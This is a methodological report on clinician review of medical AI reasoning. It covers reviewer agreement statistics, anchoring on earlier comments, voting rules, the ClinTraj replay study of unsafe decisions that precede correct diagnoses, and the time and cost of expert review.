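A checker who sees the first judgement may agree with it because it is right, or because it looks plausible and they didn't examine it closely, and the record looks the same in both cases.

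In the example above, the first clinician makes 165 marks, 70 of them right. Suppose the checker accepts half of the marks without real scrutiny and judges the other half independently. The checker would then confirm 60 real errors and 50 false alarms, so only 54% of the confirmed errors would be real, compared with 91% when the second reviewer was independent.

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had general practitioners judge sections of chatbot answers to medical questions, then read comments from earlier reviewers and from GPT-5 that pointed out possible errors. The doctors reported an error in 65% of their judgements before reading the comments and in 85% afterwards. In 8% of all judgements, they changed from reporting no error to reporting one. In another 12%, they had first said that they needed to do more research, and they reported an error in nearly all of these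 after reading the comments.

Some of the comments must have pointed to real errors that the doctors had missed, so the influence was partly useful. The design also exaggerates the shift, because an error that a doctor reported at the start counted even if the doctor later withdrew it. Still, reviewers who read a comment alleging an error before judging are clearly more likely to confirm one.

MedPRMBench, the benchmark with planted errors, relied mainly on annotators and checkers. Zheng and colleagues had a different physician check the first one's work in 98.6% of 15,982 records, and the checkers corrected 17.1% of the records. The checkers therefore did more than approve what they saw, but the correction rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed. A later spot check of 504 records found no further errors, which is surprising because physicians who labelled the same steps independently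 disagreed about 15% of them. The spot checkers probably looked for clear mistakes and accepted debatable labels.

Zheng and colleagues then used language models to filter the physicians' corrections. They adopted a correction only if at least two of three models supported it, and dropped 1,600 of 14,981 questions because the models rejected the correction. The filter may have removed some careless corrections, but it also removed questions on which doctors and models disagree, including any where the models make the same medical error. An audit of a model's reasoning is meant partly to find such errors, so its organisers shouldn't let other models overrule clinicians.

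If researchers can only have a clinician check errors that are already marked, they can at least measure how much the clinician defers to those marks. To do this, they mark some sound steps as errors and count how many of these false marks the clinician confirms.

### Two reviewers and 2,383 sentences

*FindTheFlaws* includes a set of arguments about surgery that shows how disagreement between two independent reviewers affects an error rate. Recchia and colleagues took 55 questions with two possible answers. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each wrote one argument for every answer, 220 in total. Half of the arguments defend the wrong answer, so errors are much more common than in ordinary traces.

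An international surgical resident and a British general practitioner marked every sentence that seemed illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously flawed. They worked independently, except that the resident could see the general practitioner's conclusions on five of the questions.

| Who faulted the sentence | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 598 | 25% |
| Only one | 479 | 20% |
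| Neither | 1,306 | 55% |

The two reviewers agreed on 1,904 of the 2,383 sentences (80%): both faulted 598, and neither faulted 1,306. But the share of flawed sentences is 25% if both reviewers must fault a sentence and 45% if one is enough. Readers need to know which rule a report used to interpret its error rate. Otherwise, two papers could publish these two figures from the same reviews, and a reader would think that one model was almost twice as bad as the other.

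The published counts don't show how many of the 479 disputed sentences each reviewer faulted, so nobody can calculate the exact kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance. The split makes little difference to kappa, which is 0.56 if each reviewer faulted half of the sentences and 0.58 if one reviewer faulted them all. But the split would help explain the disagreements. If the resident faulted most of the disputed sentences, the general practitioner may have lacked the surgical knowledge to see those errors. An even split would suggest that both reviewers missed errors or that the instructions were vague.

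Recchia and colleagues labelled the disputed sentences "ambiguous" and kept them as a separate group. This is better than forcing them into one of the other two groups, because users of the data can then decide how to count them.

### How well clinicians agree on medical traces

To measure agreement for MedPRMBench, Zheng and colleagues had pairs of physicians independently label 1,000 altered traces containing 5,763 steps. The physicians agreed on 84.7% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.69 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.71), which is good for a task of this kind.

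Both physicians started from the same labels, which the system had proposed, and each label stood unless the physician changed it. This made agreement easier, since two physicians who accepted every label without reading would have had a kappa of 1. They would probably have agreed less if they had labeled independently, but the data don't show how much less.

The errors were also very common, because Zheng and colleagues had planted them. A kappa of 0.69 with 84.7% agreement implies chance agreement of about 50%, so the physicians must have labelled roughly half of the steps as faulty. If two reviewers of a strong model agreed equally often but each marked only 10% of the steps as faulty, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be (0.847 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.15.

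In the MamaReason review, Adewuyi and colleagues gave two clinicians 35 reasoning traces with no planted errors and no proposed step labels, though the clinicians could see the automatic grader's verdict on each answer. One question was whether the model had gone through the possible diagnoses at least three times without adding anything new. Both clinicians said yes for 7 traces, only the first for 8, only the second for 5, and neither for 15.

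The two clinicians agreed on 22 of the 35 traces, or 62.9%. The first clinician said yes 15 times and the second 12 times, so chance agreement is (15/35 × 12/35) + (20/35 × 23/35), or 52.2%. Kappa is (0.629 − 0.522) / (1 − 0.522), or 0.22. With only 35 traces, the 95% interval is roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so the clinicians may have agreed no more often than they would by chance.

Their answers to other questions were worse.

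| Problem | First clinician | Second clinician | Both | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless repetition | 15 | 12 | 7 | 63% | 0.22 |
| Too little reasoning | 13 | 3 | 1 | 60% | −0.02 |
| Missed critical information | 3 | 1 | 0 | 89% | −0.04 |
| Finding given the wrong weight | 4 | 1 | 0 | 86% | −0.05 |
| Invented finding | 2 | 0 | 0 | 94% | 0 |

The last three rows cover the problems most likely to harm a patient. The two clinicians marked 11 problems in these rows, but none of their marks matched. Requiring both clinicians to agree would therefore have confirmed none of these problems, even though their raw agreement was 86% to 94%.

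Some reviews report much better agreement. Hou and colleagues found a kappa of 0.82 to 0.91 for error type and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.83 to 0.94 for reasoning coherence. Their experts saw the reference answer and reviewed only responses marked wrong, so they had less to disagree about.

At the other extreme, Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner (2026), in *Intelligence without intuition*, had five Austrian physiotherapists rate three models' reasoning about low-back pain on a scale from 0 to 10. The ICC was only 0.12, even for the average of all five raters' scores. For the quality of the clinical reasoning, the item with the most explicit instructions, it was 0.00. The median ratings were all 8 or 9, and no model received a score below 4. With scores this close together, the low ICC shows that the ratings can't separate the better responses from the worse ones, but it doesn't show that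 the physiotherapists disagreed widely about each response.

Careful preparation seems to help clinicians agree. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) trained six mental health clinicians and had them practise on the same rules before the review. Three of them independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, using a form with 30 defined items and without knowing which chatbot they were rating. The organisers measured agreement after every 30 conversations and gave feedback. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works with any number of raters, was 0.77. All three gave the same rating 74.7% of the time and split two to one in nearly all the other cases, so a majority vote almost always produced an answer.

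The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the high agreement could also come from the detailed form or the material. It may be easier to see whether a chatbot gave someone a crisis line than whether a diagnostic inference is sound. All the clinicians also worked for Spring Health, whose staff helped develop the test, and colleagues may share habits that outside clinicians don't.

### Why physicians disagree

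The largest analysis of the causes of disagreement uses HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, in which physicians judge whether a model's response meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. Most cases had only two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

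Borgohain and Mariathas split the variation in the judgements by source. Differences between physicians, some of whom are consistently stricter than others, accounted for 2.4%, and differences between criteria, some of which are easier to meet, accounted for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

The remaining 81.8% includes real differences between good and bad responses as well as disagreement between physicians, because the statistical model had no term for the individual response. The physicians may have agreed completely on those differences, so the disagreement rate is a better guide to how far they agreed. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two of them would differ by chance on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%, of cases. They differed on about 22%, which gives a kappa of roughly 1 − 22/35.4, or 0.38.

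For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group decision by physicians had already recorded whether the conversation involved any uncertainty, and of which kind.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement (the disputed share divided by the undisputed share) were about 2.55 times as high when context was missing (0.280 / 0.720, or 0.39) as when nothing was uncertain (0.132 / 0.868, or 0.15). When the patient's age or kidney function is missing, for example, each physician may assume a different value. Questions that medicine has not settled caused no extra disagreement, perhaps because physicians can agree that a good response should admit the uncertainty.

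This suggests that organisers should repair the cases before they try to change the reviewers. If filling in the missing context lowered disagreement in the last row to 13.2%, the overall rate in these cases would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%, a reduction of almost a third. This estimate is optimistic because nobody rewrote the cases to test it. Criteria about whether the model asked for more information were also among the most disputed, at 30%, so some of the effect may come from the criteria rather than the missing context. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and physicians still disagreed on one case in eight when they saw no uncertainty. Organisers who restored missing figures and test results while checking the answer key will already have gained some of the benefit of repairing the cases.

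Training reviewers to be equally strict would achieve much less. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The 2.4% measures only a consistent tendency to be strict or lenient, so training could still help if it taught reviewers what threshold to apply to particular kinds of decision, as the form and practice rounds in Bentley and colleagues' study may have done.

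Physicians may also disagree because their own verdicts change when they judge the same case again. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so its data can't be used to measure how often this happens. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In an audit, the organisers can return a few traces to the same reviewer some weeks later. If the reviewer often changes the verdict, disagreement with a colleague is weak evidence about either person's medical views.

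### What more reviewers add

Averaging several reviewers' scores cancels some of their individual errors. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers' scores, where r is the reliability of one reviewer's scores:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.43, then 43% of the variation in one reviewer's scores comes from real differences between the traces and 57% from individual error. Averaging three reviewers' scores leaves the real variation at 43 and divides the error variation by three, to 19. The reliability of the average is therefore 43 / (43 + 19), or 0.69.

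A reliability of 0.43 is a realistic starting point. Borgohain and Mariathas cite this ICC between clinicians from MedHELM, a large evaluation of medical language models. If it describes a single clinician's scores, the formula gives these values:

| Reviewers | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.88 |

Going from one reviewer to three adds 0.26, while going from five to ten adds only 0.09. Three reviewers are therefore a sensible choice for most scored reviews, and five are justified when the scores of individual traces matter.

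The formula can also estimate the reliability of a single rater from that of a group's average. The five physiotherapists' average rating had a reliability of 0.12, which implies about 0.03 for one rater. Reaching 0.80 would take 147 physiotherapists. When the required number is that large, the organisers need a different scale or more varied material.

### Why more reviewers do not remove a shared bias

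The formula holds only if the reviewers' errors are unrelated. If all the reviewers trained under the same outdated guideline, or all give extra credit to fluent writing, their errors will be in the same direction and averaging won't remove them.

Worse, a bias that reviewers share raises the measured reliability. Suppose that, of the 43% of variation that reviewers share, 30 points reflect the medical quality of the traces and 13 reflect how well they read. The ICC is still 0.43, because reviewers share both parts. With five reviewers, individual error falls from 57 to 11.4 points and reliability rises to 0.79 as before, but medical quality accounts for only 30 / 54.4, or 55%, of the variation in the average score. Adding more reviewers could not raise that share above 30 / 43, or 70%.

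In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight language model answers agreed on 59% of MedQA questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong according to the answer key. On MedXpertQA, a harder benchmark, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The MedQA key may be wrong in some of these cases. Clinicians should share mistakes less often because they differ from one another more than a model's repeated answers do, though doctors who learned from the same textbooks aren't fully independent either.

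The same paper tests a remedy that organisers could adapt. When the models received evidence against their unanimous answer and answered again, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where they had been wrong, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the cases where they had been right. A panel of clinicians could do something similar by reading the guideline passage that counts most strongly against its verdict. However, most of the models' wrong answers did not change, so a verdict that the panel keeps may still be wrong. Choosing reviewers from different specialties and countries addresses the problem before the review begins, but leads to more disagreement.

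### When most reviewers miss the error

Voting also misses errors that too few people notice. Cecil and Freedman tested how many errors are missed this way. They collected 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, 140 of which came from a prompt designed to insert a factual error. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers marked the answers section by section, and GPT-5 searched the same sections for errors.

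The team then sent 834 sections to adjudicators. In nearly all of them, the first reviewers had disagreed with each other or GPT-5 had found an error that they had not. General practitioners and a separate group of fact-checkers both judged every section, and the fact-checkers had to find published evidence for their verdicts.

The general practitioners found errors in 692 of the 834 sections. Measured against their verdicts, a single first reviewer had caught only 21% of the errors, but first reviewers were right 87% of the time when they marked something as an error.

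Majority voting is the wrong rule for reviewers like these. If each of three reviewers independently catches 21% of the errors, at least two will catch a given error only 11% of the time, while at least one will catch it 51% of the time. A majority vote would therefore discard most of the errors they found, even though a mark made by only one reviewer was usually right.

The 21% may be too high, because the comments had pushed the doctors' verdicts towards finding an error. The adjudicators also sometimes counted false citations and missing information as errors, although the first reviewers' instructions did not cover these. But the figure may instead be too low, because adjudicators hardly looked at sections that nobody had marked, so the total leaves out errors that everyone missed. A check on another dataset, MedExpert, also found missed errors. GPT-5 marked 65 sections that MedExpert's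 annotators had passed, and medical experts confirmed an error in 51 of them.

The medical professionals among the first reviewers caught a smaller share of the errors than the students and AI researchers did. One possible reason is that Cecil and Freedman asked only the students and researchers to consult at least one source. Organisers should probably require every reviewer to do so.

Adjudicators also disagreed. Two general practitioners judged 114 of the sections and differed on 22 (19%). Two fact-checkers differed on 66 of 203 (33%). The doctors were least consistent when judging a section free of errors. At least one of them did so for 24 sections, but both did so for only two. Like Elangovan and colleagues, Cecil and Freedman therefore treat an adjudicator's verdict as one more opinion.

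A review can use these findings as follows:

1. Two clinicians review each trace separately and consult guidelines.
2. The organisers collect every mark that either clinician made, without a vote.
3. A third clinician judges the steps that only one of them marked, mixed with some that neither marked, before seeing any comments.
4. The third clinician then reads the first reviewer's reason and records any change of verdict.
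5. The error counts as confirmed if two clinicians support it with a reason that fits the case and the guideline.

Informed clinicians will still disagree about some steps. Cecil and Freedman left such sections out of their reference labels, which is reasonable for testing software. Audit organisers should report the number of disputed steps separately, with the reasons on each side, because a hospital that follows one of the competing guidelines may consider such a step a plain error.

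## Correct diagnoses reached through unsafe decisions

A model can name the right disease at discharge after days of advice that could have harmed the patient. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, measured how often this happens. Their procedure, ClinTraj, replays a patient's stay in stages, and the model makes a decision at each one. They ran it on 300 cases from three sources, and clinicians rated the decisions for a sample of those cases.

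| Source | Cases | Average decisions before the final one | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital | 96 | 3.8 | 7 |
| MIMIC-IV, a database of US hospital records (cardiology admissions only) | 96 | 4.8 | 4 |
| ASCENT, short teaching cases from several specialties | 108 | 1.7 | 4 |

In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the teaching cases from MedQA questions. They divided each question into stages, such as the history, physical examination and laboratory results, and added the diagnoses a doctor should suspect at each stage, with reasons. Physicians annotated 680 questions. A language model drafted annotations for another 558, and a physician and a medical student corrected the drafts.

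The seven systems were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three smaller open-weight models and two workflows in which several copies of a model consult each other. Only the three smaller models and one workflow ran on MIMIC-IV and ASCENT.

### Replaying a case

For the Chinese records, a language model first split the account of each stay into single events. Each event had an exact quotation from the record and the day on which a doctor could first have known about it. If the day was uncertain, Chen and colleagues used the latest plausible one, so a dating mistake would usually hide information instead of revealing it early. The replay then runs as follows:

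1. At admission, the model reads the information available so far. It gives a working diagnosis and recommends tests, treatment and a disposition, meaning where the patient should go next, such as home or intensive care.
2. On each later day with new results, the model sees those results and its own earlier decisions, then decides again. It never sees the doctors' assessments or plans.
3. Once all the results are in, the model gives a final diagnosis with a treatment and a discharge plan.

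Chen and colleagues also gave five models the complete record and asked what they would have decided on each earlier day. An automated grader rated 77.8% of the final diagnoses acceptable, about the same as the 77.4% in the replay. But 88.7% of stays had at least one clinically unacceptable earlier decision, compared with 55.3% in the replay. In about half of the earlier decisions, the models explicitly relied on results that did not exist yet.

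Hindsight can also enter through the wording of a case. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency admissions. The models picked the right diagnostic category 25.4% of the time from information recorded at or before arrival, 39.7% from the kind of summary that benchmarks use, and 45.3% from the history in the discharge note, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. Deleting disease names did not change the gaps. The gaps are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the arrival records lack the history a doctor would have taken at the bedside.

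ClinTraj's MIMIC-IV cases use the admission sections of discharge notes, so they may contain some of this hindsight, which would probably make the models look safer than they are. In the Chinese cohort, 79 of the 96 admission notes include the referring doctor's diagnosis, which the ward doctors also had. The models' working diagnosis in this cohort already matched the final diagnosis in 87.4% of the earlier decisions. This part of the audit therefore mostly tests how the models manage a patient whose disease they have already identified.

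The replay is easier than work on a ward in one way, because the model receives every result the patient's doctors obtained, including those from tests it did not request. In Ling (2026), *From Hindsight to Foresight*, GPT-5.5 correctly diagnosed 33.1% of 181 cases after requesting three findings itself. It correctly diagnosed 73.5% when it could look through the completed case and pick the three most useful findings. A model that had to order the tests itself might therefore do worse than it did in ClinTraj.

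### Rating a decision

Reviewers divide each decision into claims, tests, treatments and the disposition, and add any urgent action the model left out. They rate each part on two scales. A higher rating is better on one scale and worse on the other.

| Score | Clinical validity | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unacceptable | None |
| 1 | Not ideal but defensible | Mild and easily reversed |
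| 2 | Acceptable | Moderate, such as avoidable deterioration |
| 3 | (not used) | Severe, such as death or permanent injury |

A decision's validity score is the lowest among its parts, and its harm score is the highest. A decision with a harm score of 2 or 3 counts as potentially unsafe.

In an invented example, a 64-year-old man is admitted to hospital with chest pain on exertion. On the second day he has pain at rest, which can be a sign of a heart attack. The model diagnoses chronic coronary disease, orders a heart ultrasound, continues his aspirin and statin, and plans to send him home the next day.

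| Part of the decision | Validity | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: chronic coronary disease, with no mention of a possible heart attack | 1 | 0 |
| Test: ultrasound scan of the heart | 2 | 0 |
| Treatment: continue aspirin and statin | 2 | 0 |
| Disposition: home the next day | 0 | 2 |
| Omission: no new heart tracing or troponin blood test | 0 | 3 |
| Whole decision | 0 | 3 |

The patient would receive the whole plan, so its sound parts would not protect him from the missing tests. Averaging the parts would give a validity of 1 and a harm of 1, which would make the plan look defensible and only mildly risky.

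Suppose the hospital's doctors did run the tests, which ruled out a heart attack, and the final diagnosis was chronic coronary disease. The model's diagnosis was correct from the start, but its second-day decision was still unsafe because nobody could have known then that the pain at rest was harmless.

An omission counts as an error only if the action was due at that stage or the model explicitly declined it, so one missing test is not counted again every day.

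### The reviewers and what they knew

An automated grader rated every decision, but the main results are based on clinicians' ratings of a weighted random sample. A run is one system's path through one case, and the sample covered 300 of the 1,289 runs, containing 1,372 decisions. Each decision was rated independently by three annotators from a pool of ten with clinical backgrounds. They saw the stages in order and could not change a rating after submitting it.

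The median of the three ratings became the label. For example, harm ratings of 1, 2 and 2 gave a label of 2. If the harm ratings differed by two points or more, as with 0, 1 and 3, one of three senior physicians decided. A senior physician also decided if the validity ratings ran from 0 to 2, or if an annotator disputed a critical treatment, a discharge or an emergency action. These rules sent 23.0% of the decisions to a senior physician.

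The senior physicians also checked a random 10% of the remaining decisions and changed whether 2.0% of those counted as unacceptable or potentially unsafe. That is about two of roughly 106 decisions, so the true rate could be as high as 7%. The check is also weaker than an independent review because the physicians saw the annotators' ratings and reasons. All three were co-authors of the study and had helped define its criteria.

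Reviews of care by human clinicians work in much the same way. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two internists read each patient's record in chronological order and took their disagreements to senior colleagues.

All of ClinTraj's reviewers knew the patient's final diagnosis. Chen and colleagues disclosed it so that reviewers would notice risks that the model had missed, and set four rules to limit hindsight:

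- Judge each decision on the evidence available at that stage.
- Accept any defensible alternative.
- Do not penalise a model for missing the final diagnosis before the evidence supports it.
- Rate harm as moderate or severe only if there is a credible consequence for this patient.

Experiments on human care suggest that reviewers find such rules hard to follow. In *Using case vignettes*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) had 191 Dutch doctors rate the care in written cases and randomly varied what they were told about the outcome. In a case of abdominal pain, 44% rated the care adequate when told the patient had done badly, compared with 88% when told the patient had done well and 84% when told nothing. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, by van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), 62 supervisors gave identical reasoning by trainees 5.25 out of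 10, below the pass mark of 6, when the patient came to harm and 6.26 when the patient recovered.

ClinTraj's reviewers learned the diagnosis but not what happened to the patient after each decision, so the effect may be smaller. Reviewers may excuse the missing tests if they know that the man with chest pain had only chronic disease, or judge them more harshly if they know that he had a heart attack. Chen and colleagues could have measured the effect by withholding the diagnosis from some of the annotators.

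### How often a correct diagnosis hid an unsafe decision

In the Chinese hospital's cases, 78.6% of runs ended in an acceptable diagnosis. The table covers only those runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Share of runs with at least one earlier decision that was | Chinese hospital | MIMIC-IV | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially unsafe | 55.2% (42.9–66.9) | 76.2% (59.5–87.5) | 39.6% (25.8–55.3) |
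| Clinically unacceptable | 24.8% (16.3–36.5) | 51.0% (34.9–66.9) | 24.3% (18.5–32.0) |

Even at the lower ends of these intervals, a correct final diagnosis is poor evidence that the care leading to it was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its hospital runs, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision.

Reviewers accepted some potentially unsafe decisions because they thought a reasonable doctor might have made the same choice despite the risk. In at least 30% of the hospital runs with an acceptable diagnosis (55.2% minus 24.8%), they found a potentially unsafe decision but no unacceptable one. Severe potential harm was much less common, at 11.3% of these runs.

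The number of decisions per run could explain nearly all of the difference between the three sources, so the difference may be weak evidence about their patients or hospitals. A run counts as unsafe if any one of its decisions is, so longer stays give a model more chances to fail. If each decision independently had a 25% chance of being unsafe, runs with 1.7, 3.8 and 4.8 decisions would include an unsafe one about 39%, 66% and 75% of the time. For the three smaller models, which ran on all three sources, the actual rates were 39.6% on ASCENT, 63.6% at the Chinese hospital and 76.2% on MIMIC-IV. Organisers who want to compare hospitals should also report the rate per decision.

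In the hospital cases, 42.0% of the failures clinicians identified were omissions of an urgent action, the most common type. Settling on a diagnosis too early came next, at 15.0%. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their single consultations, where omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Both results give reviewers another reason to write the decision list before reading the model's answer.

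The share of potentially unsafe decisions rose from 23.0% at admission to 29.0% at the last stage before the final decision.

### What happened after a correction

A doctor who notices an unsafe decision can reject it or explain what is wrong. Chen and colleagues compared these two responses by returning each run to its first serious error and continuing it several times from there with the same evidence, changing only the feedback. Clinicians rated 150 of these errors, 50 from each source, without knowing which feedback the model had received.

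| Feedback | First error resolved at the next stage | New unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% (17.0–32.0) | 16.0% |
| A request to reconsider, with no reason | 24.8% (18.0–33.1) | 19.7% (13.6–27.6) |
| The problem, the right action and the reason for it | 73.6% (65.2–80.6) | 30.2% (22.8–38.8) |

Telling the model it was wrong without explaining why resolved hardly any more errors than saying nothing. Explaining the error resolved far more, whether as a structured list or in ordinary prose. But new unsafe problems, unrelated to the first error, were 10.5 percentage points more common after an explained correction than after an unexplained one (95% interval 1.9 to 19.1). In 39.6% of the corrected runs, the model resolved the error with a defensible decision and then stayed free of new unsafe problems for two stages.

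Chen and colleagues suggest that the models kept following a correction after new results had made it out of date. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21.0% of the new problems after an explained correction and 13.0% after a bare rejection. If each affected run had one new problem, these claims occurred in about 6.3% and 2.6% of runs, a difference of less than 4 points that would explain only about a third of the extra harm. A detailed correction may also lead a model to change more of its plan, which creates more opportunities for error.

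There is separate evidence that an earlier judgement in the prompt can sway a model. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, how likely intensive care patients were to need a ventilator within a day. With the current evidence unchanged, raising the earlier risk estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26.2 percentage points.

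The corrections test has two weaknesses. First, the automated grader picked out the first errors, and clinicians confirmed only 84 of the 150. However, the results for those 84 were similar, with 11.0 points more new harm after an explained correction than after a bare rejection. Second, a language model wrote the corrections, and clinicians rated only 72.0% of them fully valid. Doctors might write better ones, so the test doesn't show how well a model would recover under a doctor's supervision.

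### How far clinicians agreed about harm

In a separate pilot, all ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors. Kappa was 0.28 for whether the decision contained an error, 0.16 for whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 for whether it was unacceptable. The grader had already flagged all 50 decisions, so they may have been too similar to produce a high kappa. But agreement was also poor in the main review, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23 for harm and 0.28 for validity, compared with 0.63 for the final diagnosis.

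If 0.23 is the reliability of one annotator's harm ratings, the average of three annotators' ratings has a reliability of about 0.47 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The label on any single decision is therefore uncertain before a senior physician reviews the widest disagreements.

Random labelling mistakes don't cancel out in the headline figure either, because one false alarm makes a whole run count as unsafe. If reviewers wrongly labelled 5% of safe decisions as unsafe, about 18% of completely safe runs would be counted as unsafe, at 3.8 decisions per run. Missed errors can make unsafe runs count as safe, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger. The intervals in the results table cover uncertainty from sampling runs, but not the chance that another panel would draw the line between mild and moderate harm differently.

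Doctors who review other doctors' work also have difficulty agreeing. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners agreed on whether avoidable harm had occurred in 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12 because such harm was rare. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports a kappa of 0.66 for whether care had harmed a patient and 0.03 for whether the harm was preventable, though from only 19 records. Agreement may be better when reviewers rate specific actions from a list. On a nine-point scale, Wu and colleagues' experts gave ratings within a three-point range for 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. This is a lenient definition of agreement, but the result suggests that ClinTraj's reviewers might have agreed more if they had first settled which actions each stage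 required.

The automated grader was much stricter than the clinicians. It rated 50.0% of all decisions potentially unsafe, while the clinicians rated 23.5% that way. The clinicians gave a lower severity rating to 71.0% of the decisions the grader rated severe. By the grader's ratings alone, 77.0% of the hospital runs with an acceptable diagnosis would have included an unsafe decision, instead of 55.2%.

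No doctors went through the same replay, so the results don't show whether the models were more or less safe than doctors. Wu and colleagues made that comparison for single consultations. Their 101 generalist physicians scored below the leading models on a measure that gave more weight to more harmful errors, even when they had AI help. Comparing doctors and models in stages is also practical, as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) shows. Physicians and a model listed possible diagnoses at three points in real emergency visits, and graders scored the lists without knowing who had written them. That comparison covered only diagnosis, but ClinTraj's organisers could extend it to harm by having reviewers rate the hospital doctors' recorded plans alongside the models' decisions, with the source hidden.

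ClinTraj also audits decisions rather than reasoning traces. Each decision came with an explanation of at most 150 characters, so reviewers could see that a model had not ordered a troponin test, but often could not tell whether its reasoning had left out the test or included a reason to reject it. A developer would correct an omission differently from a faulty judgement. With an open-weight model, the organisers could save the full trace at every stage and have reviewers judge its steps against the evidence released by then.

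## What the review costs and how far automated graders can replace it

Few organisers can pay clinicians to judge every step of every trace. The budget usually determines how many traces clinicians review, how many clinicians read each one, and whether software does part of the work.

### How long clinicians take

The clinicians who reviewed Adversarial MedQA reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, according to Recchia and colleagues. Two clinicians reviewed each of the 319 questions, so the review took roughly 308 hours (2 × 319 × 29 / 60). The true total is probably higher, because a few hard questions usually take far longer than the rest, which raises the mean above the median used here.

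Other reviews took less of clinicians' time, or much more. Zhou and colleagues report that experts took an average of 3,708 minutes (about 62 hours), apparently to review one model's answers to the 500 questions in their benchmark, MedThink-Bench. Ajmal M. and colleagues estimate that *CLExEval* took 1,000 hours, including the time to prepare the cases. Their panel of two physicians and two senior interns produced 5,600 scores for 400 responses.

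| Review | What the clinicians did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Med-Gemini relabelling | Answered a question and judged its key | 4 minutes per question |
| MedThink-Bench | Counted the required steps that a trace contained | 7 minutes per trace |
| Adversarial MedQA | Answered a question and wrote a critique of the model's answer | 29 minutes per question |
| CLExEval | Prepared rare cases and gave each response 14 scores | 2.5 hours per response |

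With a range this wide, organisers should time a few clinicians on ten traces before they set a budget.

### What 160 physicians can read in two months

Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) report a far larger review in *SafeMed-R1*. To produce training data for a Chinese medical model, they had 160 physicians review 362,130 candidate questions with written reasoning in two months. They kept 311,088, each approved by at least two licensed clinicians.

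That makes at least 622,000 approvals, or about 3,900 per physician. Two months have about 43 working days, so each physician approved about 90 items a day. A physician who reviewed for eight hours a day would have had about five minutes per item, or 80 seconds at two hours a day. These figures don't count the time spent on the 51,000 rejected candidates. If each approval had taken the 29 minutes that Recchia and colleagues' clinicians needed, the approvals alone would have taken about 300,000 hours, but 160 physicians working full time for two months have about 55,000.

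In five minutes, a physician can spot an obvious mistake but can't also work out an independent answer, consult a guideline and write down reasons. The scores are consistent with a quick review. On a scale from 0 to 2, 94.2% of the items received a 1 for the structure of their reasoning, 94.6% received a 1 for completeness and 96.4% received a 2 for clinical value. Ding and colleagues conclude that structure and completeness are the weak points of the reasoning, but physicians who gave most items a default score would have produced the same pattern, and so would very uniform material. Either way, scores that vary so little don't help much in separating good reasoning traces from bad ones.

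Ding and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, answer each question up to five times, and sent the 6.4% that it got wrong every time to an expert panel. If that is 6.4% of all candidates, reviewing each question twice at 29 minutes per review would take about 22,000 hours, which the 160 physicians could have managed. But this screen finds hard questions and faulty answer keys, not unsound reasoning that leads to the right answer.

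The 86 physicians who worked on MedPRMBench had a much lighter load. Nearly every one of the 14,982 candidates was read by two physicians, an average of about 350 readings per physician. Even at 29 minutes per reading, that would be about 170 hours of work for each of them.

### A budget for 200 traces

Published accounts give more information about time than about money. Zhou and colleagues list the cost of expert evaluation as "NA", and Ding and colleagues report paying their physicians but not how much. Organisers are better off budgeting in hours and applying local rates.

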